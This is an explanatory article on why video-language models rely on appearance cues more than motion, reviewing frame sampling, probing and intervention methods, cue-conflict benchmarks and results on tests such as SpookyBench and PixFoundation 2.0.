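# Why video-language models rely on appearance more than motion, and what follows for machines that act on what they see

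## How video reaches a model, and what relying on appearance means

A video-language model is a neural network that takes frames from a video and a written question or instruction, and produces text. People use these models to caption footage, search long recordings and answer questions about what happens in a clip, and closely related models steer cars and robot arms. Video-language models are usually good at naming what is in the picture but much worse at reporting how it moves. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models short videos of a single shape sliding left, right, up or down. Most of the models named the shape's colour correctly but picked the right direction only about one time in four, which is what they would get by guessing.

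A photograph of a car facing the camera from thirty metres away shows the car's shape, its colour and the road around it. Motion blur aside, the photograph is the same whether the car is parked or approaching at 36 km/h. Shape, colour, object identity and background are appearance cues, which single frames contain regardless of the order they come in. Motion cues, such as direction, speed and expansion, exist only in the change from frame to frame.

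That change is easy to work out for the approaching car. An object of width W at distance Z covers w = fW/Z pixels, where f is a constant of the camera. With f = 1,000 and a car 1.8 metres wide, both cars start at 60 pixels. The parked car stays at 60, while the one approaching at 10 metres a second measures 90 pixels after one second and 180 after two. Dividing the width in pixels by its rate of growth gives the time left before contact, Z/v, where v is the car's speed, without knowing the distance. At the start, the width is 60 pixels and growing at 20 pixels a second, so contact is three seconds away.

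Someone who saw only a photograph of a car could still guess whether it was moving, because cars at the kerb are mostly parked and cars in the lane are mostly moving. A model relies on appearance when it guesses this way even though the frames it received show the movement. The guess is often right, so ordinary test questions can miss this reliance.

### From frames to an answer

Suppose the street clip lasts ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and the question is whether the car is approaching. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, LLaVA-Video-7B, the open model they examined most closely, would receive eight evenly spaced frames out of the 300.

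The vision encoder turns each frame into numbers. In this model it is SigLIP, a network that its developers trained to match still images with captions. It takes a 384-by-384-pixel version of the frame, divides it into squares 14 pixels wide, about 27 by 27 of them, and returns a list of numbers for each square, a visual token. Every frame goes through alone. Nothing that SigLIP returns for the third frame depends on the second, so its output can record where the car is and how wide it looks, and cannot record that the car is getting wider. (Some other models merge patches of neighbouring frames at this point.)

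The projector, here two small layers, then converts the encoder's numbers into a form the language model accepts. The system also pools neighbouring squares, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens, or roughly 1,500 for the whole clip. The language model receives these tokens in order, followed by the words of the question. In its attention layers, each position can draw on the positions before it, so this is the first stage that can combine information from two frames. If the model compares the car's width in frames two and three, it does so here.

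The model produces its answer at the last token position of the input, called the readout position. After the final layer, the internal state there is a list of numbers, which an output layer turns into a score for every word or letter the model could produce next. In a multiple-choice test, the highest-scoring letter is the answer. Information about movement can be lost at several stages before this. The sampled frames may not capture the movement, or the encoder and projector may blur the positions it depends on. The language model may never compare the frames, or it may compare them without the result affecting the answer.

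### Movements that fall between the frames

Gemini models take one frame per second unless a developer sets another rate, and Google warns in its developer documentation that fast action can lose detail at that rate. The rate is low because every frame takes up tokens, 66 at low resolution and 258 at higher settings. At low resolution, a model that accepts a million tokens can hold about three hours of video at one frame per second, but at 30 frames per second the images alone would fill it in under nine minutes of video.

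Other systems cap the number of frames. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) notes that a cap lowers the effective frame rate as the video gets longer. *The Escalator Problem* (2025), a paper on AI for accessibility, gives a typical case in which 64 frames over five minutes come to about one frame every five seconds.

Sampling can miss a brief event or capture it in only one frame. Suppose an event lasts d seconds and frames arrive every Δ seconds, with d shorter than Δ. If the event starts at a random moment, it appears in one frame with probability d/Δ and never appears in two. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb and back in 0.4 seconds appears in a frame 40% of the time at one frame a second, and 80% of the time at two. Two frames never show the step at either rate, so no pair of frames records its direction. Guaranteeing two frames requires at least five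 frames a second.

For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 videos with questions whose answers depend on brief events like this. They timed 609 of these events in a sample of 300 videos, and 87.7% lasted no more than a second. They chose the videos for their brief events, so the figure describes their test and not video in general, but a pedestrian entering the road is one of the cases they have in mind.

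Sparse frames can also make one movement look like another, an effect engineers call aliasing. If a wheel with one painted spoke turns clockwise at nine tenths of a turn per second, and the video has one frame a second, each frame shows the spoke nine tenths of a turn further on. That looks exactly like a tenth of a turn backwards, so the wheel seems to turn slowly anticlockwise. At a full turn per second it would seem to stand still, as would a hand waving once a second. Two frames a second would show the first wheel turning the right way, but a wheel turning slightly faster than once a second would still seem to turn backwards. A repeating movement needs more than two frames per cycle, and below that rate no later stage can recover it from the frames alone.

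Sampling more frames can help. Liu and colleagues tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Gemini models, and found that denser sampling improved results for some of them. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, still scored only 39.6% under the main settings. In a subset they audited, many errors remained even where human reviewers judged the sampled frames sufficient to answer.

Other models do worse when given more frames. *LazySloth* (2026) tests models on clips a few seconds long, short enough for every frame to fit into the model's input. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 47.0% at one frame a second to 11.5% with all frames on one set of clips, and from 54.0% to 32.7% on another; Gemma 4 E4B stayed about level. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), the older open models Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video did best at about five frames a second and dropped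 clearly at 15 to 25. That paper attributes the drop to redundant tokens, which overfill the input and spread the model's attention across too many tokens. Overfilling cannot explain the Qwen result, since those clips fitted. Another possible cause is that developers mostly train these models on sparse frames, so dense ones are unfamiliar. Neither test isolates this cause.

People also fail when they see too few frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested three people and four models, including GPT-4o, on videos whose content becomes visible only through change over time. The people scored above 95% at 20 to 30 frames a second, 59.4% at ten and 0% at one. The models scored 0% at every rate. A low frame rate is therefore enough to cause failure, but raising it does not by itself make the models succeed.

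Since September 2026, some Gemini models have been able to depart from the fixed frame rate. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a mode in which the model searches the video and reloads chosen stretches at a higher frame rate, for instance to inspect rapid motion. They claim up to 7% better accuracy and up to 88% fewer tokens on standard video tests. These are Google's own figures, with no separate results for motion. The model can still miss a brief event, because it must find some sign of it in sparse frames, sound or transcript before it can reload that moment.

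### When the output is a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes camera images and an instruction as input, but it outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. In some designs, the language model produces tokens that represent small movements of an arm, gripper or steering wheel, and each token has its own readout position. In others, a separate network called the action head takes the language model's internal states as input and generates a short sequence of continuous commands. These action-head designs produce no answer letter, so a researcher testing whether motion in the video affects the output has to study the states that the action head receives.

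A model controlling a machine has only past and current images to work from, whereas a model answering a question about a finished clip can use the whole event. Some robot models take only the current image as input, so they get no motion cue from vision and cannot tell whether a car is parked or approaching. Computing also takes time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres a second moves two metres before the command takes effect, and a cup on a belt travelling at 0.3 metres a second moves six centimetres, which is enough for a gripper to miss it. To control the machine well, the model has to act on where the object will be.

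A machine's actions also change what it sees next. A robot that reaches slightly to one side of an object can correct itself using the next image, so it may handle slow objects well without estimating their speed. When the camera is on a moving vehicle, a parked car also grows in the image as the vehicle approaches it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model ignores motion" can mean three things, each of which needs its own experiment: that the model's answers follow appearance, that its internal states contain no information about motion, or that the states that do contain it don't affect the answer.

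Experimenters test whether a model's answers follow appearance by keeping the appearance fixed and changing the movement, or by building a cue conflict, in which appearance and motion point to different answers. They then count the model's answers. Because these tests need only the answers, they work on any model, including closed ones that outsiders can reach only through a paid service. Experimenters have to avoid static cues that reveal the movement. If everything that moves right starts near the left edge, a single frame is enough to answer correctly, so Lee and colleagues randomised where their shapes started and stopped. A wrong answer does not show where in the chain the movement was lost.

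Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a model's internal state at some stage contains particular information, such as the direction of motion in a clip. They run many labelled clips through the model with its weights frozen, record the state h at that stage for each clip, and fit a simple classifier on some of these records. The classifier computes a weighted sum, w_k · h + b_k, for each possible direction k and picks the direction with the largest sum. Its accuracy on the held-out clips shows how easily the direction can be read from h. Lee and colleagues used the same linear classifier at every stage, fitting it on 70% of the clips and testing it on the other 30%. They kept it simple because a more complex classifier might work out the direction by itself.

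Even a weighted sum, though, can compute motion from positions. Suppose the encoder's numbers for each frame contain the horizontal position x of a dot, and the probe receives the frames side by side in order. The probe can give the last frame's position a weight of +1 and the first frame's a weight of −1. The result is x_last − x_first, which is positive if the dot moved right and negative if it moved left. The probe would score almost perfectly even if the encoder stored only positions, because the probe does the subtraction itself.

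The probe reached 99.8% on LLaVA-Video-7B's encoder output. SigLIP processes each frame alone, and a dot moving right passes through the same kinds of places as a dot moving left, so averaging over the frames would make the two alike. The probe could score 99.8% only if it had access to the order of the frames. The result shows that the encoder keeps position precisely enough for a probe to compute direction, but not that the encoder itself represents direction. The evidence that the model represents direction is stronger at the readout position, where there is a single state for the whole clip and the probe can't compare separate frames. Even there, a probe could compute direction by taking the difference if the state held the start and end positions separately.

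A state may contain the direction of motion without affecting the model's answer. The output layer scores each candidate answer j by a weighted sum of the state h, u_j · h. Let p be the pattern in h that stands for "moving right". If u_j · p is about equal for all the candidates, then strengthening or weakening p changes every score by about the same amount and the choice stays the same, though a probe tuned to p can still detect it. Shuffled options make the model's task harder, because "right" may be option A in one question and C in the next, so the readout state has to combine the movement with the list in the prompt. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the probe recovered direction from readout states with about 95% accuracy, while the model answered 27.6% of the questions correctly.

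Only an intervention tests what a state does. The experimenter changes it, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and checks whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues did this with a version of LLaVA-Video-7B that they had first trained further on direction questions. For each direction they averaged the readout states of all clips moving that way and subtracted the average over all clips, which gives a vector for, say, "right". With v̂ as that vector scaled to length one, they replaced h by

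h′ = h + (m − v̂ · h) v̂,

which sets the strength of the "right" component to m, its usual value in simple videos, and leaves everything else in h unchanged. On their hardest synthetic clips, photographed objects over photographed backgrounds, accuracy rose by 15.5 points.

So this component can drive the answer, at least in the retrained model. But the experimenters chose v̂ for each clip from its true direction, so they partly supplied the right answer. To learn how much the model normally depends on the component, one could write in a wrong direction and see whether the answer flips, or remove the component and see whether accuracy falls. Probes and interventions both require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open models, which are mostly smaller than the leading closed ones.

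### Texture, backgrounds and single frames

The cue-conflict method became well known through still images. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues used software to put the surface of one object on the outline of another, such as elephant skin on a cat, and recorded which of the two objects a network named. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) used the same images. The measure is shape bias, the number of answers that name the shape divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. People score 96%. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scores 22%, although it does well on ordinary photographs.

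Gavrikov and colleagues found that vision-language models favor shape over texture, though much less than people do. Among the models they could test with multiple-choice questions, all from 2023 and 2024, shape accounted for 52.9% to 73.8% of choices between the two cues. Most scored above CLIP, an image-text network that often serves as their encoder and chose shape about 60% of the time. The encoder's output contained both cues, and the language model tended to suppress one of them. Asking for texture or shape in the prompt could lower one model's share of shape choices to 49% or raise it to 72%. Shape and texture are both appearance cues, so these results don't measure the use of motion, but they do show that the encoder alone doesn't determine which cue a model favors.

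Early video models could rely on the background instead of movement. Networks for action recognition, which label a clip with an activity such as skiing, train on data in which skiing happens on snow, so they can use the snow to identify the activity. *PixFoundation 2.0* (Siam, 2025) lists the main early studies: Li and colleagues (2018) examined how much objects, scenes and people alone reveal about the action, Choi and colleagues (2019) masked parts of the picture, and Kowal and colleagues (2022) shuffled frames and disturbed the measured motion. Models that learned from text had the same weakness. *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hendricks and Nematzadeh in which image-text models handled verbs largely by relying on the objects that go with them, and a study by Park and colleagues in which video-text models relied on static cues even when given several frames.

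Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, gave old and new models the same test. Each video placed a person from one clip on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The answer choices for each question were the person's action, the action that fits the background and three unrelated actions. The last column is calculated from their figures with the shape-bias formula.

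| Model | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Person's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (action-recognition network) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 39% |
| CLIP (one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% | 35% |
| SigLIP2 (one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% | 30% |
| InternVL3-8B (video-language model) | 40.3% | 48.8% | 45% |
| InternVL3-78B (video-language model) | 45.7% | 48.4% | 49% |

The video-language models do better, but they still name the action suggested by the background slightly more often than the one the person is performing. Going from 8 to 78 billion parameters raised the number of correct answers but barely changed the background errors, whereas using more frames improved both. Zhou and colleagues also trained Slow-Only on people cut out from their surroundings. Background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%,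 so the background had been helping the model get many answers right. A pose, or a violin under the chin, is visible in a single frame, so a model can name the person's action correctly without using any movement. The table is therefore not a pure measure of how well models use motion.

Test questions had the same flaw. In 2022 Buch and colleagues examined how well questions about a video can be answered from one well-chosen frame. Siam found that the problem persists in tests written specifically about motion, where a model has to mark the object that a phrase describes. A model can find the "cow shaking head and looking at us" without detecting the shaking if only one cow faces the camera, and the "dog playing with monkey" without detecting the playing if there is only one dog.

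## Videos in which appearance and motion disagree

Suppose a video shows a toy car facing right while someone pulls it backwards, to the left, and a model is asked whether the car is moving left, right, up or down. The way the car faces suggests "right", but its movement shows "left", so the answer indicates which cue the model followed. "Up" or "down" would mean that it followed neither. If the car drove forwards, both cues would lead to the same answer, so a correct answer wouldn't show which one the model used.

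One such clip isn't enough, because a model may answer "right" to every clip. The experimenter also needs a clip where the car faces the other way but moves in the same direction, and one where it faces the same way but moves in the opposite direction. If the answers change when the car is turned round but not when its movement is reversed, they depend on appearance.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) applies this idea to still images. The study counts the answers that name the side the illusion favours, n_ill, and the answers that name the other side, n_other, over the original and reversed images together. It then computes

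D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other).

A model that always picks the top gets D = 0.5, because reversing the image moves the illusion to the other side. D rises above 0.5 only if the answers follow what is in the picture.

The wording of the options can also favour one answer. In *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?* (2026), models chose between two captions for a movement, and one caption may sound more natural than the other. The study therefore scored the same captions again with an unrelated movement, and counted only the improvement over that score as evidence that the model had used the motion.

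In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a coloured blob moves in one of eight directions over eight frames, and a small model has to generate the sound that belongs to that direction. In training, the colour always matched the direction, so the model could use either. When the colours changed but the movements stayed the same, accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A version trained to ignore colour changes stayed at 100%, so the task could be learned from motion. The ordinary version had learned to rely partly on colour because colour was enough during training.

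### Preferring appearance or failing to read motion

A model that answers that the toy car is moving right may have detected the movement but still based its answer on the car's appearance, or it may have detected no movement and had only appearance to use. Its answer to the conflict clip is the same in both cases. To separate them, the experimenter needs clips in which appearance gives no hint of direction, for example with a plain ball in place of the car. The table shows the expected accuracy of four imaginary models.

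| Model | Cues agree | Appearance gives no hint | Cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows motion | high | high | high |
| Detects motion, but appearance overrides it | high | high | below chance |
| Cannot detect motion and uses appearance | high | chance | below chance |
| Uses neither cue | chance | chance | chance |

Low scores in the middle column don't prove that the model lacks motion information. LLaVA-Video-7B failed on plain moving shapes even though a probe could read the direction of motion from its readout state. Lee and colleagues found the same gap when the model answered in words or free text instead of letters.

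Another way to look for a preference is to change the instruction while keeping the video fixed. Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, using their videos of people on mismatched backgrounds. Telling the model to consider only the person lowered the share of answers that named the background's action by 4.75 percentage points, and the best of 20 automatically written prompts lowered it by 9.85 points. The model had the same frames each time, so inability can't explain the errors that the prompts removed, though it may explain many of those that remained. Like the earlier results on these videos, this one concerns the conflict between person and background more than the conflict between motion and appearance.

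### The same movement with a different look

In *SemanticMoments*, Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) built videos that separate appearance from motion more strictly. They tested video features, the lists of numbers a network computes for a clip, rather than models that answer questions. These features matter here because video-language models start from similar ones.

Their synthetic test has 250 sets of three five-second clips: a reference clip, a clip with the same movement but one changed visual factor, and a clip that starts from the same picture as the reference but has different movement. The changed factor is the still objects in the scene, the clothing or other attributes of the moving subject, the subject itself, the camera angle, or the rendering style, with 50 sets for each. To get identical movement, they generated two versions of a starting picture, joined them, and had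 the video generator WAN 2.2 animate both at once from a single prompt.

They then used each reference clip as a search query and ranked all the other clips by how similar their features were to the query's. A search succeeded if the clip with the same movement came first out of nearly 750.

| Features | Still objects changed | Clothing changed | Subject replaced | Camera angle changed | Style changed | Average |
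|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (image network) | 30% | 88% | 18% | 62% | 24% | 44.4% |
| X-CLIP (trained with text) | 68% | 80% | 12% | 64% | 32% | 51.2% |
| VideoPrism (video network) | 64% | 90% | 28% | 68% | 22% | 54.4% |
| V-JEPA2 (video network) | 92% | 98% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 74.4% |
| I3D (images and measured pixel motion) | 98% | 96% | 74% | 74% | 80% | 84.4% |
| SemanticMoments on DINOv2 | 96% | 98% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 86.4% |

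Changing a person's clothes had little effect on most of the features. Replacing the person, or turning a realistic scene into a painting, made DINOv2, X-CLIP and VideoPrism miss the clip with the matching movement in most cases. A miss doesn't always mean that the lookalike clip ranked first, since any of the other clips could have done so. The table therefore shows how much each change of appearance disturbs the features, but not how often a clip with matching appearance ranks above one with matching motion.

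The last row uses the same image network as the first, with no further training. The difference lies in how the method summarises the frames. Like SigLIP, DINOv2 returns a list of numbers for each small square, or patch, of a frame. A common way to get from there to one description of the whole clip is to average over time, which mostly keeps what the clip looks like. SemanticMoments adds two other statistics. For one number f in one patch, over T frames, it computes

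μ = (f₁ + … + f_T) / T,

m₂ = [(f₁ − μ)² + … + (f_T − μ)²] / T,

m₃ = [(f₁ − μ)³ + … + (f_T − μ)³] / T.

The second moment, m₂, is the variance and measures how much the number changes. The third moment, m₃, measures whether the number is mostly low with brief rises or mostly high with brief drops. Say the number is 4 when a hand covers the patch and 0 when it doesn't. If the hand covers the patch in only the last of four frames, the values are 0, 0, 0, 4, which gives μ = 1, m₂ = 3 and m₃ = 6. If the hand arrives in the second frame and stays, the values are 0, 4, 4, 4, which gives μ = 3, m₂ = 3 and m₃ = −6. The two movements have the same variance, but their third moments have opposite signs.

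The method computes the mean, variance and third moment of every number in every patch over 32 frames, then averages each statistic over the patches. It joins the three resulting lists, weighting the mean by 1, the variance by 8 and the third moment by 4. Two clips count as similar if their joined lists point in nearly the same direction.

None of these sums depends on the order of the frames. The values 4, 0, 0, 0 give the same moments as 0, 0, 0, 4, so with an image network such as DINOv2, a clip gets the same description when played backwards. A door opening would match the same door closing. SemanticMoments therefore detects which parts of the picture change and in what proportion of the frames, which is enough to find a matching movement in this test, but it can't represent direction. The good score in the last row shows that much of what the plain DINOv2 features missed was still in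 the frames before averaging removed it. These features failed because averaging lost information, not because one cue overrode another.

Real footage was harder. Huberman and colleagues collected 40 reference clips, asked people which other clips showed the most similar movement, and hid each match among 1,000 candidates. SemanticMoments on DINOv2 found the match for 17 of the 40 clips, while I3D and V-JEPA2 each found 11 and plain DINOv2 found 5. With only the mean and variance, SemanticMoments found at most 6, so nearly all of the gain depends on the third moment. The researchers compared different weightings of the moments on the same 40 clips, and with equal weights the method found only 12 matches, so its advantage may be smaller on new footage.

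### A moving object beside a frozen copy

Video-language models don't have to average their frames, so they might do better. In *PixFoundation 2.0*, Siam tested models that receive a phrase such as "the elephant walking to the left" and must outline that elephant throughout the video. The score, out of 100, averages how well the outlined area overlaps the correct one and how well the contours match.

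Siam first built a comparison system that chooses the object from a single frame. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, marks the object in that frame, and SAM 2.0, a program for following outlines, tracks it through the rest of the clip. This system scored 52.0 when it used the first frame, and 57.4 when Qwen2.5-VL could first look through the video and pick the frame that best fitted the phrase. Sa2VA, a model that processes video, scored 58.9. So for most of these phrases, a system that chooses the object from one well-chosen frame does about as well as Sa2VA.

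For the main test, Siam froze the best-fitting frame for the length of the clip and placed it beside the original video. Only the elephant in the original is walking, so the model should mark that elephant and not its frozen copy. To control for the unusual split screen, Siam placed a blank picture beside the video in a separate test.

| System | Original video | Beside a blank picture | Beside a frozen copy |
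|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.5 | not reported | 22.8 |
| VideoGLAMM | 48.2 | 47.9 | 21.6 |
| RGA | 56.1 | 54.7 | 28.2 |
| Sa2VA | 58.9 | 54.8 | 28.5 |
| Molmo 2.0 with SAM 2.0 | 70.0 | not reported | 40.5 |
| Single-frame system, chosen frame | 57.4 | not reported | 28.1 |

The blank picture lowered scores little, while the frozen copy roughly halved most of them, which is about what one would expect from a model that doesn't use motion at all. The overlap score is the area shared by the marked and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. If each elephant has area A and the model marks both, the shared area is A and the total is 2A, which gives ½. A model that marks one elephant at random also averages ½. Sa2VA ended up level with the single-frame system, which can't tell the two elephants apart by their movement. GPT-5 and Molmo 2.0 kept more of their scores, about two thirds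 and 58% respectively, though GPT-5 marked the objects poorly to begin with.

The frozen copy is not clearly wrong for phrases that describe still objects, such as "the parked vehicle". When Siam removed these 148 phrases from the 793, Sa2VA's score still fell from 60.6 to 30.5.

This test is closer to the middle column of the table of imaginary models than to a true conflict, even though it includes a misleading picture. The object looks much the same on both sides, so appearance hardly favours either, and a model that could match the movement to the phrase would probably not mark the copy. The halved scores therefore suggest that most of these models can't use motion to locate an object, rather than that they detect the walking elephant but choose the still one.

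Siam also retrained the vision encoder and projector of Molmo 2.0 on clips of this kind. The model's score on videos shown beside a frozen copy rose from 40.5 to 48.6, while its score on ordinary videos barely changed. Training can therefore reduce some of the weakness. But a model can also pass more of these tests by learning to avoid any half of the screen that never changes, which is easier than connecting "walking to the left" with a particular movement. Siam's other test, which puts a reversed copy beside the video, doesn't allow this shortcut because both halves move.

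### When the model expects a particular ending

In a Newton's cradle, a row of steel balls hangs on strings, and when the ball at one end hits the row, the ball at the other end swings out. In *Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight*, Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used the video generator Sora to make a clip in which the last ball stays still. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the balls' motion, it said the last ball swung out as usual.

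Moezzi and colleagues use this clip and the model's answer as an illustration in a paper for the position paper track of ICML, a machine learning conference. A single example doesn't show how often models make this mistake. Appearance also explains only part of it. The model identifies the cradle by its look, and its description then follows an event expectation, a learned assumption about how such an event normally unfolds.

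The example also doesn't show whether Gemini could detect the motion. A ball on a 15-centimetre string takes about 0.4 seconds to swing out and back. If Gemini used its default rate of one frame a second, a normal swing could fall between two frames, so frames showing the last ball at rest would not rule out a swing. A fair comparison would add a video of a normal cradle at the same frame rate and one of an unfamiliar device with the same movements.

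The same paper has a small test that comes closer to this. Moezzi and colleagues took 50 three-second simulated collisions that follow ordinary physics and 50 that break it, gave five models 16 frames of each, and asked whether an object changes direction after the collision. If the models followed their expectations, they should do well on the ordinary collisions and badly on the surprising ones. GPT-4o's scores of 59% and 47% fit that pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 57% and 63% don't. If each clip counts as one observation, a model that guesses would usually score between 36% and 64%, and all ten scores in the test fall within that range. The models could barely answer the question even when the physics was normal, so their errors on the surprising clips are weak evidence about whether they followed their expectations.

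*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from tests of ten open models on clips of people. Some clips show an action with a predictable ending, such as a dive or a long jump, but stop before the ending. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each clip shows the final action, such as the landing, and also had them describe what the person does. They asked each question in a negative form as well, because many models tend to answer "yes" to anything. Of the errors they tested for, adding the missing ending was the most severe. The results show that models report movements that appear in none of the frames, although these clips, unlike the cradle, don't contradict the expectation.

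### Recognising the objects and still getting the answer wrong

A model could also fail these tests because it doesn't recognise what is in the video. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving 27 models 8,000 questions about real videos. The questions covered how things move and change, what people are trying to do, and how a scene looks from another viewpoint. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57.3% correctly. Eleven people who each answered all the questions averaged 90.6%.

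For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues wrote a recognition control, an easier question about something a model has to see to answer the original. If the original asks where a golf ball ends up relative to a player, a control might ask whether there is a golf ball. The models received the same 16 frames for both questions. Six of the seven models they tested this way answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 points above their scores on the corresponding benchmark questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 40.5% on the controls and 38.0% on the benchmark questions. Poor recognition may explain most of that model's failures, but it can't explain most of the failures of the other six.

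The gap doesn't measure a preference for appearance, because the videos contain no conflict between cues. It doesn't measure motion alone either, because the controls are easy by design, whereas the wrong options for the benchmark questions imitate typical mistakes such as confusing left and right. When human raters sorted 300 errors from three models, an estimated 28.8% came from losing track of where and when things happened, 23.7% from taking the wrong viewpoint, 14.2% from wrong physical predictions, and 12.1% from failures of recognition. So the study supports the fairly modest claim that most of these models can recognize the necessary objects but still fail to work out what happens to them. The closed models in this study and in the tests by Siam and by Moezzi and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and none of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

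### Varying the strength of the misleading cue

A model may follow a misleading cue only when the cue is strong, so an experimenter has to vary the cue's strength to find out. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) did this with still images, asking eleven models which of two objects is closer to the camera. Closer objects usually look larger and sit lower in the picture. They rendered scenes in which these cues agree with the true depth, scenes in which one cue points to the wrong object, and scenes in which the cues are unrelated to depth.

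Qwen3-VL-8B chose the closer object 94.4% of the time when the cues agreed, and 42.8% when vertical position was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it followed the misleading cue almost every time. When Zou and Marttinen then kept the depths fixed and gradually enlarged or lowered the farther object, the models chose it increasingly often.

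In the scenes where Qwen3-VL-8B was 42.8% accurate, a linear probe on its internal states for the two objects identified the closer one in 99.0% of cases. Strengthening that signal raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%. For this model and this task, these results are good evidence of a preference, because the model has the depth information but bases its answers on another cue.

Motion research doesn't seem to have a test like this yet. Chen and colleagues come closest. In part of their test, the model has to say what a person is doing with an object, and the options are the true action, an action people usually perform with that object, another action with the same object that the clip doesn't show, and "none of these". They measured how strongly an object suggests an action by comparing how common the action is with that object and how common it is overall:

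PMI = log [P(action | object) / P(action)].

If drinking made up 30% of the actions involving a cup but 5% of all actions, the association between cups and drinking would have a value of log 6. Chen and colleagues report that stronger associations led to more errors. Zhou and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern for backgrounds. CLIP, which receives one frame, named the action associated with the background in 89% of the videos set in a weather forecast studio and in none of those with a ballet background. But the objects and scenes compared may also differ in other ways, and neither study varied how clear the movement was.

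*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) instead varied the clarity of the correct evidence, again in still images. Six models had to name the colour of unusually coloured objects. As the actual colour became harder to see, the object's usual colour influenced the answers of five models more.

A motion test could vary both sides with the toy car from the start of this section. Let a be how clearly the car's front is visible and m how fast the car moves the other way. A simple model of the answers is

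log [P(answer follows appearance) / P(answer follows motion)] = αa − βm,

where α and β are the weights that the model under test gives to the two cues. The experimenter would fit them to the answers over many combinations of a and m. If β is zero, a faster car never changes the answer, and the model isn't using the motion at all. If β is above zero, the model does use it, and the answers switch from appearance to motion at a speed of m = αa/β. A high switching speed would then measure a preference for appearance in a model that can read motion. The speeds would have to stay low enough for the sampled frames to capture the movement, since a car that leaves the picture between two frames would make any model look as if β were zero.

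## Shapes and camera movements that no single frame shows

The cars and elephants in the tests so far were recognisable in every frame, so a model could always rely on their appearance. *Time Blindness* removes that option with SpookyBench, a test of 451 videos that each hide a word, an object or a moving scene in black-and-white noise, like the picture on an untuned television. A paused video shows only noise. When it plays, the noise inside the hidden shape moves differently from the noise around it, which makes the shape visible.

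### How moving noise hides a word

To hide a word, the researchers start with a stencil of it and two sheets of random noise, N₁ and N₂. In frame t, the pixel in column x and row y is

N₁(x, y + vt) inside the word and N₂(x, y − vt) outside it.

One sheet slides up and the other down, each by v pixels per frame. Both have the same share of white pixels, so a single frame gives almost no hint of where the word is.

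Two frames are enough to find the word. Inside it, except at the edges, every pixel equals the one v rows below it in the previous frame. Outside, the two pixels match only by chance, about half the time if half the pixels are white. A program that makes this comparison everywhere and averages the results over small areas gets a value near 1 inside the word and near ½ outside. Subtracting one frame from the next wouldn't reveal the word, because pixels change equally often in both regions. Subtraction would help with the 57 moving scenes, where the noise moves in the foreground and stands still elsewhere.

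People find such shapes without effort. The visual system groups things that move together and separates them from things that move differently, a principle psychologists call common fate. The motion-energy model is one account of how it detects the movement. The model uses filters that respond when a pattern of light and dark shifts in a particular direction, whatever the pattern looks like. *Time Blindness* cites a study by Tangemann and colleagues, who compared such a model with 40 neural networks built to measure motion. In a task with moving random dots, the motion-energy model picked out shapes about as well as people did, but the networks failed. A fairly simple mechanism can therefore find these shapes, but networks don't necessarily learn it, even when their task is to measure motion.

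### Scores of zero

Six people watched all the SpookyBench videos and identified 98% of them correctly. All 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The prompts told the models what kind of content to look for and that it was visible only through change over time. Some models answered with timestamps or repeated the prompt, and the Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. As of June 2026, the newest models on the *Time Blindness* project page were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025. There don't seem to be published results for the leading models of late 2026.

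A model could detect the movement and still score zero, because it has to name the hidden thing. The researchers therefore trained two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, on the easier task of telling videos with a hidden shape from plain noise. Both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, according to the supplement to *Time Blindness*. But V-JEPA 2 processes frames together, and its features did fairly well in Huberman and colleagues' search for matching movements, so an inability to combine frames can't explain its failure here.

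Image size might explain why the models miss the shapes. The videos measure 960 by 540 pixels, and their noise consists of squares one to three pixels wide. The two networks received clips of 256 by 256 pixels. If the whole picture was shrunk to that size, each new pixel covers about eight old ones, and averaging eight random black and white pixels leaves only about a third of the contrast. Video-language models often shrink frames too. Compression can also weaken the noise, because video formats save space by discarding fine, irregular detail. The experiments don't test either explanation separately. The human scores show that people could see the shapes in the videos they watched, but not how much of the noise remained after a model had processed the frames.

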